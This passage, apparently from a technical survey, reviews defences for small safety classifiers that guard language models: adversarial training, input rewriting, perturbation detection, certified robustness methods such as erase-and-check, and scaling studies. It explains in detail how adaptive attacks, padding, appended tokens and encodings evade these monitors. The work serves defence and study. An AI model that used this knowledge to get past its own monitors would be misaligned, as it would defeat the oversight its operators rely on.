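Kanwat kept whole families of attacks out of training, along with the sentences used to test them. These attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the original guard, and 0.8% and 1.6% of the time against two trained versions. A filter that searched for known attack patterns let through no attacks from the familiar families but 23% of the left-out ones. It also flagged 59% of harmless texts with an unusual layout, compared with 5% for the trained guard. The trained guard was about as accurate as the original on ordinary text.

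Training with plain "harmful" and "harmless" labels as the target stopped the left-out attacks as well as training on the most harmful part did, but the guard trained on labels partly learned to ignore added text. When only the added text was harmful, it flagged fewer than 9% of the messages, while the guard trained on the most harmful part flagged all of them. Testing only the original attacks would not have revealed this new weakness.

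The good results also depended on an attacker who did not adapt. Kanwat ran a search guided by the trained guard's own scores, with up to 300 queries per request, and it succeeded on 47 of 50 requests. In 34 of these cases, the search placed the added text in a position that occurred in only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples. The test on left-out families could not reveal this gap because those families all placed text in positions the familiar ones also used. For 26 of the 47 requests, the search could also succeed by adding only ordinary harmless text, so the guard still had the old weakness to padding.

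Cao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, and their guards held up much better. Given ten attempts per sample instead of the five allowed in training, the attacker succeeded on 3.1% of samples against one guard and 5.6% against the other. But ten attempts are far fewer than 300, and the attacker was the same program that had produced the training attacks. IBM's Granite models give further reason for caution, since training on examples from gradient-based searches did not protect them against a new search of that kind.

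Training on attacked examples can therefore help a small monitor a lot if attackers reuse published methods or can make only a few attempts. The benefit is much less reliable if attackers can use the monitor's scores to search for inputs that evade it.

### Rewriting the text before classification

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can try to undo the attack before classifying the text, as spelling correctors undo misspellings. Gupta and colleagues trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to reverse word swaps. They ran TextFooler on a training set and saved every intermediate version of each text. T5 learned to turn each version back into the original and to leave unaltered texts unchanged. The table shows the percentage of texts on which each attack failed for a BERT classifier with and without the rewriter.

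| Attack | Film reviews (SST-2), without | Film reviews, with | News, without | News, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.8 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 73.0 |
| PWWS | 13.4 | 22.9 | 43.2 | 63.9 |
| TextBugger | 31.3 | 40.5 | 47.7 | 63.9 |
| DeepWordBug | 18.6 | 25.3 | 38.9 | 49.7 |
| BAE | 33.9 | 34.2 | 84.8 | 87.3 |

The rewriter helped most against TextFooler, the attack it was trained on, and hardly at all against BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by less than half a point. The rewriter did much better on news items, possibly because they are longer and contain more words that point to the topic.

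One rewriter can protect several classifiers. The version trained to protect BERT on film reviews also raised the share of failed TextFooler attacks against RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%. On news, which was not in its training data, the share rose from 18.2% to 30.8%.

The rewriter's size is the main difficulty in using it with a small monitor. The rewriter in the table has 220 million parameters, about twice as many as BERT. A version with 60 million barely helped. Averaged over the five attacks on film reviews, 21.9% of attacks failed with it, compared with 20.4% with no defence. A version with three billion parameters raised this to 45.9%, but it is as large as a guard model. Classifying a text took 95 milliseconds with the 220-million-parameter version and 22 milliseconds with a defence that retrains the classifier.

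Gupta and colleagues did not test their method on toxic text and advise doing so before using it on such text. A rewriter learns to replace odd words with likelier ones, so, like a spelling corrector, it could remove the one word that makes a request harmful. The operator should therefore classify both the original and the rewritten text and keep the higher score. This would prevent the rewriter from hiding harm that the monitor found in the original, but it would add some false alarms.

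### Detecting altered text

Another option is to leave the text alone and estimate whether someone has altered it. Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, use the fact that adversarial examples tend to lie close to the point where the label changes, so that small changes to them have large effects. Their method, GPS, first computes a vector *e* for the whole text and uses gradients to find the 20 most influential words. It then masks these words one at a time and measures how far the vector moves:

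sensitivity of word k = 1 − cosine similarity of e(text) and e(text with word k masked)

A small recurrent network with about 257,000 parameters takes each word's sensitivity and influence, in order, and predicts whether the text is adversarial. On average, masking a word moved the vector by 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in ordinary ones. The ratio was almost the same when the researchers masked random words, so altering a text seems to make all of it less stable, not only the replaced words.

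Tuck and Verma tested GPS on film reviews, business reviews and news with two encoders and three attacks. Its accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8%, and BERT-Attack was usually the hardest to detect. Half of the test texts were successful attacks. A detector that is 90% accurate on such a test, with its errors split evenly between attacks and ordinary texts, would flag 100,000 of every million ordinary messages. Even sending them all to a larger model for a second check would be expensive.

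GPS also adds a gradient computation and 20 more encoder runs for every message. Masking only five words kept about 98% of the performance, which would bring the computation closer to a practical level for a small monitor.

Detectors, like retrained classifiers, can fail on unfamiliar attacks. A detector trained on TextFooler examples worked well on DeepWordBug's misspellings, with an F1 of 0.915. But one trained on DeepWordBug's misspellings scored 0.943 on those and 0.649 on BERT-Attack's word swaps, which is below the 0.667 it would get by flagging every text in a balanced test.

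## Certificates: what can be proved about a classifier's answers

A defence tested only by attacking it may fail against a better attack, as Kanwat's trained guard did. A certificate removes this risk for one stated perturbation set, because it is a proof about every text in the set.

Robust encodings gave such a proof for typos by checking every possible encoding of a sentence, but word swaps produce too many versions to check. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) allowed up to eight similar words in place of each word of a film review, which gave the median review 10^31 possible versions.

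The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and for which the proof also succeeds. The classifier's true accuracy against the strongest possible attack lies between this figure and its accuracy against the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is usually too low because a proof can fail even when no attack would work, and accuracy against the attacks tried is usually too high because a better attack might exist.

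### Carrying the worst case through the network

Jia and colleagues avoid listing versions by calculating with ranges. For each word, they take the vectors of the word and its allowed replacements, and find the lowest and highest value in each dimension. These limits form a box that contains all the vectors. Each layer of the network then turns the ranges of its inputs into ranges for its outputs. For a linear layer with weights *aᵢ*, a constant *b* and inputs between *lᵢ* and *uᵢ*, the lowest possible output is

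lowest = Σ min(aᵢlᵢ, aᵢuᵢ) + b

If even the lowest final score for the correct label is above the threshold, no allowed combination of replacements can change the answer.

Suppose a review reads "dull contrived plot". A classifier adds the words' scores to a constant of −0.5 and labels the review negative if the total is above 0. Each word's score is *w·v*, where *v* is the word's vector and *w* = (−0.5, 1). As in the earlier example, the vector for "contrived" is (1, 2), and its replacements are "engineered" (2, 1), "artificial" (3, 2) and "forced" (0, 3). The smallest box containing all four vectors runs from 0 to 3 in the first dimension and from 1 to 3 in the second. The lowest score in the box is at the corner (3, 1), which gives −1.5 + 1 = −0.5. The attacker can also replace "dull" (0, 2) with "boring" (1, 2), and "plot" (1, 1) with "story" (2, 1).

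| Part of the total | As written | Lowest real replacement | Lowest point in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| contrived | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| plot | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last total is above 0, so all 16 versions of the review keep their label, and the proof doesn't require scoring any of them. The bound is lower than the true worst case because no word has the vector (3, 1). If the constant were −1.25, the worst real version would score 0.25 and still get the right label, but the bound would be −0.25 and the proof would fail.

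For a classifier this simple, a computer could pick the lowest-scoring word at each position. Boxes become useful in networks with several layers, but the bounds are also looser there. At each layer, the calculation assumes that all the inputs could take their worst values at once, although they all depend on the same few words. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a calculation that treats the two terms as independent gives a range from −1 to 1. For a transformer such as BERT, this kind of error occurs in every layer, and the attention steps also multiply ranges by each other. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) says that the errors build up until the bounds are too loose to be of much use.

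Jia and colleagues therefore used small networks and trained them to have tight bounds. Their training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the highest loss that the ranges allow. It starts with small boxes and gradually enlarges them. It also adjusts the word vectors so that similar words fit into smaller boxes. Without this adjustment, they could certify at most 52.2% of film reviews.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The IMDB results (full film reviews) are for the best network, and the SNLI results are for a simple network that adds up word vectors. The attack was the 2018 genetic search.

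| Training | IMDB, under attack | IMDB, certified | SNLI, under attack | SNLI, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 | 40.5 | 2.3 |
| Random replacements added | 35.2 | 0.3 | 68.5 | 7.7 |
| Training on the bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 | 75.0 | 72.7 |

After training on the bounds, the network's accuracy under attack is close to its proven accuracy, so a stronger attack using the same word list could not lower it much further. For the SNLI network trained with random replacements, the two figures are 61 points apart, too far to show how robust it is.

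Training for certification lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 81% on film reviews and from 83% to 79% on SNLI. It also took two to four times as long as ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic search took more than three hours on the same reviews.

Jia and colleagues also checked a simpler method, giving similar words a shared code, as robust encodings do for typos. They found that chains of similar words would put 19,122 of their 50,000 words under one code, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

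### Voting over altered copies

Randomized smoothing treats the classifier as a black box, so it also works with BERT. It makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and takes the majority label. If an attacker changes a few words, many of the possible copies stay the same and keep their labels, which limits how much the vote can change.

The limit is easiest to calculate for masking. Suppose that each copy keeps *s* of a text's *n* words, chosen at random, and hides the rest. An attacker has replaced *d* words. A copy is unaffected if it keeps none of the replaced words, so the share of votes for any label can change by at most

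1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

where *C(n, s)* is the number of ways to choose *s* words from *n*. The table applies this to a 20-word text with two replaced words and a classifier with two labels. The majority must be larger than half the votes plus the greatest possible change.

| Words kept | Greatest change in the vote | Majority needed for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.195 | 0.695 |
| 5 | 0.447 | 0.947 |
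| 6 | 0.521 | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.763 | Impossible |

So the classifier has to judge a 20-word text from at most five of its words. Longer texts are easier. If two words of a 200-word text are replaced, a copy can keep 20 words and the vote still changes by at most 0.190.

A long text has too many possible copies for a program to classify them all, so the program classifies a random sample and estimates the vote. These certificates therefore hold with a stated probability, such as 95% or 99.9%.

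*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces words with random neighbours instead of masking them. Each word has a set of up to 100 possible replacements. If the attacker swaps a word for a synonym, the replacement is drawn from the synonym's set instead, so the certificate depends on how much the two sets overlap. Multiplying together each word's smallest overlap with any of its synonyms' sets gives the share of the vote that the attacker can't change. If three words have smallest overlaps of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, and the other words have no synonyms, the product is 0.684. The attacker can then change at most 0.316 of the vote, so an answer with more than 0.816 of the vote keeps its majority and is certified.

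This can work even for a long review, although every overlap below 1 shrinks the product. If a chain of synonyms links fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the same set, so swapping one for another leaves the overlap at 1.

SAFER certified 87.35% of film reviews with BERT, even when the attacker could replace every word. TextFooler cut an unprotected BERT's accuracy on the same task from 91% to 20.1%. With a smaller network, SAFER certified 81.2% of film reviews and interval bounds certified 79.7%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% and interval bounds only 14.0%, so a good result on film reviews is weak evidence of a good result on other text.

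The size of the replacement sets involves a trade-off, which Ye and colleagues measured on film reviews with the smaller network:

| Largest replacement set | Accuracy, no attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 words | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 1,000 words | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Small sets make the copies too similar for a strong proof, while sets of 1,000 words make them so different that the classifier often gets the review wrong.

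### Added, removed and reordered words

A certificate that covers only word replacements doesn't apply if the attacker inserts even one word. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) tried to cover insertion, deletion and reordering as well. They randomly altered the word vectors and their order, rather than the words themselves, and classified 100,000 altered copies of each text. The table gives their best certified accuracy (%) for BERT against each kind of change.

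| Task | Ordinary accuracy | Synonyms | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 93.7 | 92.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 | 94.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 91.5 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 |

The first column comes from a different, ordinarily trained classifier, and the certified figures come from samples of only 500 texts. This can explain why certification doesn't seem to reduce accuracy here, and why some certified figures are higher than ordinary accuracy.

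The more serious problem is that these certificates hold only within a certain distance in vector space, which may be too short to reach any real inserted word. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) worked out what the certificates mean in whole words and found that, for any text longer than two words, Text-CRS doesn't guarantee protection against even one arbitrary edit.

CERT-ED counts edits directly. An edit is one inserted, deleted or replaced word, and the edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. The program makes copies by deleting each word with probability *p*. If the attacker has added or replaced *r* words, there is a chance of *pʳ* that a copy has lost all of them, and it is then a copy that the original text could also have produced. The same limit holds for words the attacker has removed. The winning label's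 share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − *pʳ*. With two labels and a winning share *m*, the certificate covers *r* edits as long as

pʳ > 1.5 − m

Suppose the program deletes 90% of the words and 95% of the copies get the label "spam". The threshold is then 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55, so the certificate covers five edits (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59) but not six (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). Even a unanimous vote can't certify more than six edits at this deletion rate. To certify even one edit, the program has to delete more than half of the words.

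CERT-ED certified this maximum of six edits for a typical email in a spam collection. Its accuracy on the collection was 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary classifier. For a typical film review it certified two edits, and accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment is harder because it can depend on a single word such as "not".

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the method, deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts because those texts can spare more. The paper tested several minimum deletion rates. The table shows accuracy without an attack and the average number of edits certified, counting misclassified texts as zero.

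| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, at least 90% deleted | Edits certified | Accuracy, at least 95% deleted | Edits certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business reviews, five ratings | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 | 48.4% | 1.4 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 | 85.3% | 4.3 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 | 97.7% | 11.6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 | 96.2% | 9.6 |

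A classifier can still judge film reviews with 85% accuracy when each copy of a long review contains only about 11 words. Accuracy holds up even better on spam and unreliable news, presumably because evidence for the label is spread throughout the text.

The method also helped against real attacks that made more edits than the certificate covered. In a test on 200 film reviews, TextFooler cut the accuracy of AdaptDel's classifier from 86% to 48.5%, and that of a classifier trained with FreeLB from 94% to 10%. On spam, accuracy fell from 96% to 94% for AdaptDel's classifier and from 97% to 51% for the FreeLB one. The attacks were limited to 3,000 queries per text.

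Requests to a chat model are a much worse fit. Many are only 15 words long, and deleting 90% of the words would leave about a fifth of the copies empty. If three words make a longer message harmful, only 27% of the copies would keep any of those words at the same deletion rate. Most copies would look harmless, so the monitor would pass the message. The program might even certify that wrong verdict, because a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct.

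A majority vote is the wrong rule for detecting harmful messages because a message is harmful if any part of it is, as Gröndahl and colleagues pointed out about hateful comments. An operator could instead flag a message even if only a tenth of its copies look harmful or, at the extreme, if a single copy does.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) built a defence for safety classifiers on that extreme rule. Their method, erase-and-check, deletes up to *d* tokens from a prompt in every allowed way. It runs a safety classifier on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the classifier flags any of them.

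Suppose a harmful prompt consists of the tokens A B C, and an attacker adds X Y at the end to disguise it. With *d* = 3 and deletions from the end only, the classifier checks four texts:

1. A B C X Y
2. A B C X
3. A B C
4. A B

The third text is the original prompt, so if the classifier flags A B C on its own, erase-and-check must also flag the disguised prompt, whatever X and Y are. This holds for any addition of up to *d* tokens, because one of the deletions removes exactly what the attacker added. The certified detection rate is therefore at least the classifier's detection rate on ordinary harmful prompts, and it can be measured without running any attacks.

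The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 20-token prompt and *d* = 3, the counts are:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Calculation | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 1 + 3 | 4 |
| In one block anywhere | 1 + 20 + 19 + 18 | 58 |
| Anywhere, in separate places | 1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 | 1,351 |

With *d* = 6, the last figure rises to 60,460.

Kumar and colleagues compared two safety classifiers. One was Llama 2, a general chat model that they asked whether each text was harmful. The other was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, which they trained on 400 harmful prompts and 400 safe ones. They also trained it on shortened versions of the safe prompts so it would learn not to flag sentence fragments.

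| | Llama 2 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts certified | 92% of 520 | 100% of 120 |
| Safe prompts passed, up to 20 tokens deleted from the end | 97% | 98% |
| Speed with additions at the end | – | Up to 20 times faster |
| Speed with a block added anywhere | – | Up to 40 times faster |

The small classifier, DistilBERT, did better than Llama 2 on every measure. Llama 2 raised more false alarms as the number of checks grew, because a mistake on any version of a safe prompt is enough to flag it. DistilBERT still passed 98.3% of safe prompts when the program deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens from anywhere in the prompt. These checks took 0.3 seconds per prompt on a data-centre graphics processor. Deleting tokens from separate places quickly became impractical, taking 0.32 seconds with up to two deleted tokens, 4.6 seconds with up to four and 28 seconds with up to six.

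Kumar and colleagues used DistilBERT's gradients to choose tokens to add to the end of harmful prompts. DistilBERT on its own missed every prompt once 12 of these tokens were added. With erase-and-check, the guaranteed detection rate on the test prompts was 100%.

However, the prompts were easy. The harmful ones were blunt requests from one public collection, and ChatGPT wrote the safe ones, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. On harder traffic, the guarantee would fall with the classifier's ordinary detection rate. LeanGuard catches only 44.8% of harmful texts at a 1% false positive rate, so erase-and-check could guarantee no more than that at the same threshold. The extra checks would also raise the false positive rate above 1%, and DistilBERT's 2% rate on easy questions is already too high for most monitors.

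Some of erase-and-check's false alarms follow from the method itself, which assumes that added text never makes a harmful message harmless. When the teacher from the earlier example asks how to report a pupil's threat, one of the shortened versions may contain only the threat, and erase-and-check would then flag the request.

Kumar and colleagues also tried three faster variants of the procedure that check fewer texts and have no guarantee. The first checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and caught more than 90% of attacked prompts. The second repeatedly deletes the token whose removal raises the harm score most. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of attacked prompts and flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones. The third uses gradients to choose the deletions and caught 76% of attacked prompts. The attacks targeted only DistilBERT, so an attacker who targeted the whole procedure might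 well do better against these variants.

Erase-and-check can certify harmful prompts against up to *d* added tokens. Ordinary smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the shortened versions, can certify at most *d*/2, because more added tokens could leave the original prompt's versions outvoted. In exchange for the wider coverage, erase-and-check gives no guarantee for safe prompts, but this loss is minor because users rarely try to make a safe prompt look harmful.

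### Checking only the last layer

The methods so far start from altered texts. Kezins and colleagues instead started from the vector *h* that a classifier computes for a whole message, and checked only the final layer. They trained three safety classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and computed *h* for 10,000 toxic texts from ToxiGen. They drew a box around these vectors, rotating the box to fit closely, and calculated the lowest harm score anywhere inside it. This is the same calculation as in the three-word example, and it is exact for a single layer.

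If the lowest score had been above the threshold, the classifier would have flagged every vector in the box. All three classifiers failed this test at both thresholds the researchers tried, with one large box and with several smaller ones.

This is less serious than it sounds, because a gap in the box need not match any real text. A box with hundreds of dimensions is mostly empty space, like the corner (3, 1) that belonged to no word, and nobody can turn a point in it back into a message.

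Kezins and colleagues reply that the gaps are real, because some of the 10,000 toxic texts themselves scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against standard thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. The large box was therefore bound to fail, because it contained texts the classifier had already missed, and the proof for that box adds nothing to an ordinary count of missed texts.

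The second method replaces the box with one or more bell-shaped distributions fitted to the same vectors, and calculates what share of the distribution scores above the threshold. At the standard thresholds, this certified coverage was 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. The table also gives results from an ordinary test on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts. The lower thresholds are the highest at which the classifiers still caught all 100 harmful texts.

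| Classifier and threshold | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Certified coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, standard | 86 | 6 | 55% |
| BERT, lower | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, standard | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, lower | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

GPT-2 has the best coverage at the standard threshold, but it is clearly the worst classifier of the three. It flags a quarter of harmless texts, and a classifier that flags more of everything will also cover more of the harmful distribution. BERT has full coverage at the lower threshold, but it also flags 59 of every 100 harmless texts. The researchers also fitted different kinds of distribution to different classifiers, so the percentages are hard to compare.

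Coverage is therefore a poor basis for choosing between monitors. It also describes a fitted curve, not a set of texts, so it gives no protection against an attacker who moves a message elsewhere in vector space. It could still help a developer find groups of harmful texts that score close to the threshold.

### Cost and security

The table compares what the main methods require for each message. The smoothing figures are the numbers of copies in the published experiments.

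| Method | Classifier runs per message | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | One, with ranges | Swaps from a fixed word list |
| Smoothing by deletion (AdaptDel) | 5,000 | A few edits of any kind |
| Smoothing in vector space (Text-CRS) | 100,000 | Small distances between vectors |
| Erase-and-check, up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | Any addition of that length at the end |

AdaptDel needed about two to four seconds per text on a data-centre graphics processor. An operator could run a guard model many times with the same computation. Certifying only a sample of test messages before release would take less computation, but the monitor would still have to classify many copies of every live message to reach its majority verdict. The experiments used 1,000 copies. A network trained with interval bounds needs only one ordinary run per message, because training builds the robustness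 into its weights.

Even where certification is practical, a high certified accuracy doesn't make a monitor secure, because an attacker can make changes outside the perturbation set. SAFER certified 87% of film reviews against its own synonym list, but when Li and colleagues attacked it on news with synonyms from another source, its accuracy was 31.8% with averaged scores. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an accuracy of 31.8% would worry any operator. The synonym lists also contain many words that change the meaning, so part of the guarantee covers texts that no attacker would want.

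Edit distance has similar limits. Huang and colleagues call it a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A paraphrase can change every word of a request. The padding that defeated older classifiers was up to 50 words long, far more than the average certificate covers, even for spam. Erase-and-check loses its guarantee if the attacker changes one letter of the original request, because no deletion can restore the original wording.

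The best argument for certificates is that a correct proof holds against every attack within the set it covers, including attacks not yet invented. Tests based on attacks can't guarantee this, and they have repeatedly made defences look stronger than they were, because the classifier's scores were overconfident or the attacker didn't adapt. A certificate also forces attackers to use methods outside the set, which may take more effort or damage their request.

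How useful a certificate is depends on whether the set of changes it covers resembles what attackers do. For erase-and-check it does to some extent, since Kumar and colleagues note that the automated attacks of the time added a block of tokens at the end of a prompt or inside it. Synonym lists are a weaker case because an attacker has little reason to stay within one. Certifying a monitor against synonym swaps also does nothing about misspellings, which usually keep more of the request intact than swaps do.

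## Whether larger classifiers resist better

Larger classifiers usually make fewer mistakes on ordinary text, so an operator whose small monitor fails under attack might replace it with a bigger one. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether that would help. They took Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text, and replaced each model's next-token prediction layer with a classification layer. The resulting classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, a range that covers both small monitors and guard models.

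Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers on 20,000 examples for each of six tasks. The first two were detecting spam and classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB). In the next two, Helpful and Harmless, the classifier had to choose which of two conversations showed better behavior by the assistant. The last two tasks, which followed simple rules, were checking whether two passwords match and identifying the longer of two words.

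All three attacks added tokens to the end of the text. The simplest tried up to 1,280 sets of ten random tokens. GCG, the gradient search that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, used the classifier's weights to improve ten tokens step by step. BEAST needed only the classifier's outputs, and built a 25-token ending one token at a time while keeping the seven most damaging versions.

Larger classifiers resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest classifier and less than 20% against the largest. On word length, size made no difference. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Accuracy on unaltered email did not predict this, since even the smallest classifier got 98% right. In a second model family, Qwen2.5, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, size seemed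 to help on IMDB and Harmless but not on spam.

The effect of a stronger attack was much more regular. If *ρ* is the attack success rate and *κ* is the attacker's computation, the results lie close to a straight line:

log(ρ / (1 − ρ)) = a · log κ + b

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9). With 100 times the computation, the odds rise tenfold and the success rate becomes 53%. Larger classifiers often had a smaller *a*, so attackers gained less from extra computation. But a classifier of any size may look safe at one attack strength and fail at a greater one.

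### After adversarial training

Howe and colleagues then ran adversarial training in rounds, using GCG as the attack. Each round added 200 attacked texts and trained on a mix of 1,000 attacked and unattacked texts. The attack grew stronger with each round.

On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds of training. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for classifiers of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on unaltered text. Larger classifiers needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each example takes more to attack and to train on. Those that started with an advantage kept it, but training did not widen it.

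Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the published data for the Pythia classifiers up to 2.6 billion parameters, following a preregistered plan. The computation needed to bring attack success below 10% grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A classifier ten times larger therefore needs about four times as much adversarial training, so it is easier to harden relative to its size. But it also needs about ten times as much computation to check each message, which matters more for a monitor. The number of training rounds also varied with size, so the exponent partly reflects how Howe and colleagues set up the training.

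Size mattered more when the test attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia classifiers against attacks that added tokens at the end of the text, then tested them with tokens inserted 90% of the way through. The larger classifiers kept most of their robustness, while the smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No size was reliably robust when the tokens were at the front. Kanwat's trained guard was similarly weak against text added in a position that was rare in its training data.

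Training against GCG also made classifiers of every size more robust to the weaker BEAST attack. Training on weaker random-token attacks helped small classifiers a little against GCG, lowering its success rate from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large ones less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small classifiers learn a simple rule about strange endings, which stops some attacks when almost all would otherwise succeed.

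### When both sides spend more

To see who benefits from cheaper computing, Howe and colleagues plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation the defender used for adversarial training. Because both axes are logarithmic, a slope of 1 would mean the attacker must double their computation whenever the defender does.

The slope was below 1 at every size, and it was even lower when the attacker used a method or position that was not in the training. If the slope were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need only 1.41 times as much compute each time the defender doubled the training compute. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute as at the start, and the attacker would need 32 times as much.

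With the same amount of training, however, larger classifiers were better protected. Howe and colleagues conclude that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. That is an extrapolation, and the largest classifiers they trained this way already require too much compute for a small monitor.

Attacking a larger classifier takes more computation partly because every step of an attack runs the classifier, and each run of a larger one takes more computation. An attacker who has downloaded the weights has to supply that computation, but the operator supplies it when an attacker sends messages to a service, so that attacker cares only about the number of attempts. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia classifiers took more attempts to fool, but Qwen2.5 classifiers of different sizes took about the same number.

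The study is also limited for this purpose because it counts getting a harmless email labeled "spam" as a success, and because it tests only attacks that add tokens, not misspelling or rewording.

### Guard models in two sizes

Bassani and Sanchez's tests of those alterations include four guard models in two sizes each. The table gives the share of 100 unsafe prompts that each size missed.

| Alteration | Llama Guard 3, 1B / 8B | Shield Gemma, 2B / 9B | Granite Guardian 3, 2B / 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B / 8B |
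|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% / 1% | 26% / 28% | 1% / 0% | 1% / 1% |
| Worst typo for each prompt | 44% / 20% | 56% / 48% | 0% / 2% | 1% / 5% |
| Worst disguise for each prompt | 50% / 32% | 64% / 64% | 0% / 2% | 7% / 4% |
| Indirect wording | 34% / 32% | 51% / 49% | 3% / 7% | 9% / 6% |
| One token found with the weights | 44% / 54% | 53% / 61% | 41% / 32% | 8% / 13% |

The larger Llama Guard missed less than half as many misspelt prompts as the smaller one, without raising more false alarms on misspelt safe prompts. The gap was 24 percentage points on 100 prompts, which is too large to be chance. But size made almost no difference on indirectly worded prompts, and in three of the four pairs a single token fooled the larger version more often. Those last gaps are only 5 to 10 points, so the safest reading is that size gave no protection against an attacker who has the model's weights.

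Young found that the smaller versions of Llama Guard 3 and Shield Gemma were more accurate than the larger ones. Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% at 1B and 48.4% at 8B, and Shield Gemma scored 62.4% at 2B and 54.7% at 9B. Roughly 65% of the test prompts were harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything would have beaten all four. The smaller versions may have scored higher just because they flag more prompts.

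Training seems to matter more than size within the range of guard models. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a method for training guard models to handle unseen input formats. Enlarging the model from 0.6 to 4 or 8 billion parameters brought only marginal gains, while the 4B version did much better than the ordinary guard model it started from. Those tests did not involve an attacker. In Polish, random noise also reduced a fine-tuned encoder's performance less than Llama Guard 3 8B's. Certified coverage doesn't settle the question either, since BERT's was lower than the much larger Llama classifier's at one threshold and higher at another.

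### Text that the classifier can't read

A separate reason to worry about small classifiers is their size relative to the protected model. If the protected model can interpret some form of writing that the classifier can't, the classifier can't distinguish a harmful request in that form from a harmless one, so it has to flag both or pass both.

In Bassani and Sanchez's tests with one simple encoding, Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every prompt, safe or unsafe, and the 8B version flagged none. Counting only missed unsafe prompts would make the smaller model look flawless and the larger one useless, even though neither could distinguish safe encoded prompts from unsafe ones.

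Canale cites Wei and colleagues, who argued for "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Taken literally, the principle would rule out small monitors.

A monitor probably doesn't need to be as capable as the model it guards, because recognising a request usually takes less ability than answering it. For example, a monitor can recognise a question about getting red wine out of wool without knowing the answer. An operator can also refuse text that the monitor can't read, if few honest users need to send it. Disguising a request can also make the model's answer less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two kinds of disguise to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find other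 disguises that reduce accuracy less.

### A theorem about filters

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of the argument from unequal ability. They showed that for any source that can produce a great many different innocent prompts, some language model can be made to give harmful replies by prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. An attacker can produce these prompts with about as much computation as the source needs.

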